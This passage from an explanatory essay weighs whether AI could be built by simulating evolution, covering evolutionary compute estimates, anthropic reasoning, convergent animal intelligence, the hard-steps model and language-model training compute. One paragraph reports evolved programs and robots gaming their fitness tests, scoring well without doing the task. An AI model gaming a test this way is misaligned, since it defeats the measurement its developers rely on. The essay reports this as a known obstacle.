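Neither total includes the computation needed to simulate a physically realistic environment, which evolution already had but a programmer would have to create. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects estimates of this computation. Sempere's tentative figures, between 5 × 10²⁷ and at least 4 × 10²⁹ operations, are too small to affect Cotra's total, but simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule would take about 10⁶⁰ operations.

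Ege Erdil avoided the question of detail by starting from energy. He divided all the sunlight that has reached Earth by the theoretical minimum energy for an operation, which gave 10⁴⁵ operations. No organism is that efficient, so Ahuja and Schmidt redid the calculation with the efficiency of the human brain, which gave 6 × 10⁴⁰, and of the whole human body, which gave 2 × 10⁴⁰. Both results are close to Cotra's figure, which is some reassurance about how much computation evolution did, but they are little help in estimating how much of it a programmer would have to repeat. Ahuja and Schmidt also spent about 15 hours trying to work out the least detailed world in which intelligence could evolve, and made little progress.

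Shulman and Bostrom doubt that a copy of nature would be the best world for evolving intelligence, because an artificial world could reward abstract reasoning directly and ignore traits such as fast reflexes. They may be right, but the artificial worlds that people have built for digital evolution have mostly stopped producing anything new. It is therefore a big assumption that we could build one that runs on little computing power and keeps rewarding greater intelligence.

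Starting the count with the first neurons also leaves out the earlier evolution of how genomes are organised. The computer scientist Eric Baum argued that this organisation is itself a valuable product of evolution that makes later evolution more effective. The history of Redcode, Tierra and Avida gives his argument some support, since people had to design a language that could survive mutation before much could evolve in those systems.

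### The scale of digital experiments

Digital experiments have been tiny compared with biological evolution. One run of the Avida experiment that produced EQU had at most 3,600 × 15,873, or about 57 million, births. Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate that between 4 × 10³⁰ and 6 × 10³⁰ prokaryotes (bacteria and similar single-celled organisms) are alive today. That is roughly 10²³ times as many, even without counting earlier generations.

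A defender of the argument can therefore say that nobody has given program evolution a fair trial. But the comparison exaggerates the shortfall, because nearly all of those microbes belong to lineages that never came close to having a brain. A larger trial also might not go much further. In Geb, each doubling of the limits on population and brain size added the same amount of complexity. If that pattern held, making both limits 10²³ times as large would add only about 76 times as much complexity as a single doubling.

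### Why our own existence is weak evidence

Suppose intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets that have life. The intelligent inhabitants of that planet will find that evolution produced them, just as they would if intelligence evolved on every planet with life. This is an observation selection effect, because nobody is around to observe the planets where intelligence never evolved. The fact that evolution produced human intelligence therefore cannot show by itself that repeating the process would work.

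Shulman and Bostrom use a coin toss to explain the two main positions on how much a person can infer from the fact that they exist. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms and must estimate the probability that the coin landed heads.

- **The Self-Sampling Assumption** tells you to reason as if you were a random member of the people who exist. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, and after tails only 1% are, so the probability of heads is 100/101.
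- **The Self-Indication Assumption** adds that your existence favours possibilities with more people in them. Before you learned your room number, this made tails 100 times as likely as heads. The room number cancels that out, and the probability of heads is one half.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, our existence is not evidence about whether intelligence evolves easily, at least if we compare ourselves only with other intelligent beings. Adding the Self-Indication Assumption makes easy evolution almost certain, because there would then be far more observers like us. Someone who accepts both assumptions should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve, even if the other evidence favours "extremely hard" by a trillion trillion to one.

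That is a strong conclusion about biology to draw from almost no biological evidence. Under the same principle, anyone who gives even a slight chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us would have to be certain that it exists. It seems safer to look for evidence in parts of evolutionary history that the selection effect does not guarantee.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Observers will always find that intelligence evolved in their own ancestry, however unlikely that was. Nothing guarantees that they will also find it in other lineages, so the repeated, independent evolution of a trait is evidence that the trait is not extremely hard to evolve.

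The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, memory and the use of tools. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also use tools. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, separated from us for about 100 million years, have done well on similar tests.

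This is good evidence that getting from a simple nervous system to a clever animal did not take extraordinary luck. It does not show the same for earlier steps, since all these animals inherited nervous systems from the same ancestor. Even the later steps may have depended on a lucky trait of that ancestor. For example, eyes evolved many times, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins inherited from a shared ancestor.

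It also doesn't cover the final step to human-level intelligence, because no other living species has reached that level. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the first species to reach it may prevent others from doing the same, as humans have by driving other species extinct and occupying the niche. Octopus brains might also work in a way that could never scale to human abilities.

### The hard-steps model

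The physicist Brandon Carter argued that intelligence typically takes much longer to evolve than a star lasts, probably making Earth a lucky exception. Intelligence took more than four billion years to appear here, a large part of the period for which the Sun allows life on Earth. Carter saw no reason why the typical time should match the lifetime of a star, and if it were much shorter, we would probably have appeared much earlier. On his account, Earth was lucky to pass a few "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than the whole habitable period. According to Nautilus, Carter proposed two such steps, the origin of the genetic code and the final development of the human brain. Others have added the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells and multicellular animals.

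Robin Hanson compared the evolution of intelligence to picking five locks by trial and error in one hour, when the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Almost everyone fails. Among the few who succeed, the three hardest locks take about the same time, roughly a quarter of an hour each, because anyone who was slow on one of them ran out of time. The same would be true of a lock that takes a million years on average. We therefore cannot tell from Earth's history how hard a hard step was, but we can use it to limit how many there were.

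If each step has a small, constant chance of happening once the previous one is complete, the chance of completing *n* of them by time *t* is proportional to *tⁿ*. Among planets where intelligence appears within the habitable period *t*₀, the share where it has appeared by an earlier time *t*ₑ is

(*t*ₑ/*t*₀)*ⁿ*

With 4.4 billion years gone and 1.1 billion left, *t*ₑ/*t*₀ is 0.8.

| Number of hard steps | Share of successful planets at least as early as Earth |
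|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1.2% |
| 100 | One in five billion |

Hundreds of lucky steps are therefore very unlikely. The model also implies, with high confidence, that at most one hard step has occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. But some kinds of luck would not show up in the model. If most planets quickly evolve a type of nervous system that can never scale up, and it crowds out better types, intelligence will be rare, but the timing of evolution on the planets where intelligence does appear will not show this.

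If evolving intelligence required even a few hard steps, a simulation of one Earth would usually fail. Erdil estimated that allowing for this could raise Cotra's total by up to six orders of magnitude, to 10⁴⁷ operations.

Mills and colleagues argue in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in February 2025) that there may have been no hard steps. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Mills said that the necessary transitions "may not have been hard or unlikely in the available time". On this view, some steps came late because conditions such as the amount of oxygen in the air did not allow them sooner. A step that seems to have happened only once may also have happened in other lineages that died out.

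This history is possible but has not been demonstrated. It still weakens Carter's case by giving another explanation for the timing. Carter's argument also depended on how long Earth will stay habitable. An extract from the Mills paper in Cowing (2025) puts the end of life on Earth 1.0 billion years from now, plus or minus 0.5 billion. With seven hard steps and 4.5 billion years elapsed, the share of planets as early as Earth would be 48% if 0.5 billion years remain and 13% if 1.5 billion remain. For program evolution, the Mills proposal would reduce the number of worlds an experimenter needs to simulate, but each world would have to include the changing conditions that made the next step possible.

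### Whether engineers could shorten the search

Evolution had no goal of producing intelligence, and much of its selection acted on other traits, such as those involved in the contest between parasites and immune systems. Intelligence also has drawbacks, since brains need energy and take time to mature, and learning is of little use to an animal that will soon be killed by predators. Shulman and Bostrom add that mutations that have always been lethal keep occurring. An engineer could avoid such waste, select for intelligence alone and arrange tests in order of difficulty. They thought this might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but saw no good way of telling which.

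Experiments give this reply some support. Cicala's populations solved more of the hard polynomials when they met the easier ones in a helpful order, and when the simulator took over the copying. But selecting for intelligence requires a test of intelligence, and selecting by test scores has often led evolution away from the intended goal. Robots selected for approaching a maze's exit mostly got stuck in dead ends, and many programs have found ways to score well without doing the task. A program that finds such a shortcut through an intelligence test has not become intelligent. This problem doesn't arise in nature, where an animal that finds a shortcut to survival has succeeded.

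Shulman and Bostrom doubted that the savings would be enough. The best supercomputer of the time performed 10¹⁶ operations per second, and they calculated that a century of improvement at the usual rate would not close the gap.

### How general AI came about

Engineers developed general-purpose AI by a different method. A language model is a neural network with a vast number of adjustable values. During training, it predicts the next piece of mostly human-written text, and an algorithm calculates how a small change in each value would affect the error. The algorithm then adjusts all the values at once to reduce the error. A mutation, by contrast, is a random change, and its score shows only whether the change as a whole helped. After this training, developers train the model further by rewarding successful answers.

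Training language models has taken far less computation than any of the evolutionary estimates. Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ operations for training GPT-6 Astra. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶. Cotra's figure for evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations, is about 10¹⁴ times the one for GPT-6 Astra. According to the research institute Epoch AI, the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a single training run would reach Cotra's figure in about 20 years, if chips, power and money allowed.

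Moravec and Chalmers's conclusion that people could build highly capable general AI before long has held up well, as has the use of evolution's computation as a generous upper limit. But the success of gradient training does not confirm that intelligence was easy to evolve, because the training did not repeat evolution's search. People designed the networks and the training methods, and the training text records what evolved brains have learned over thousands of years. The 10²⁷ operations exclude the computation that produced those brains and that text.

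The existence of human beings establishes that unguided evolution can produce intelligence at least once, in a world as rich as Earth, given a billion years of nervous systems and an unknown amount of luck. The evolutionary route may still be open for programs, since nobody has run program evolution with anything like 10²⁷ operations, let alone 10⁴¹, and a result from biology is not enough to predict how a particular programming language and virtual world would behave at that scale.
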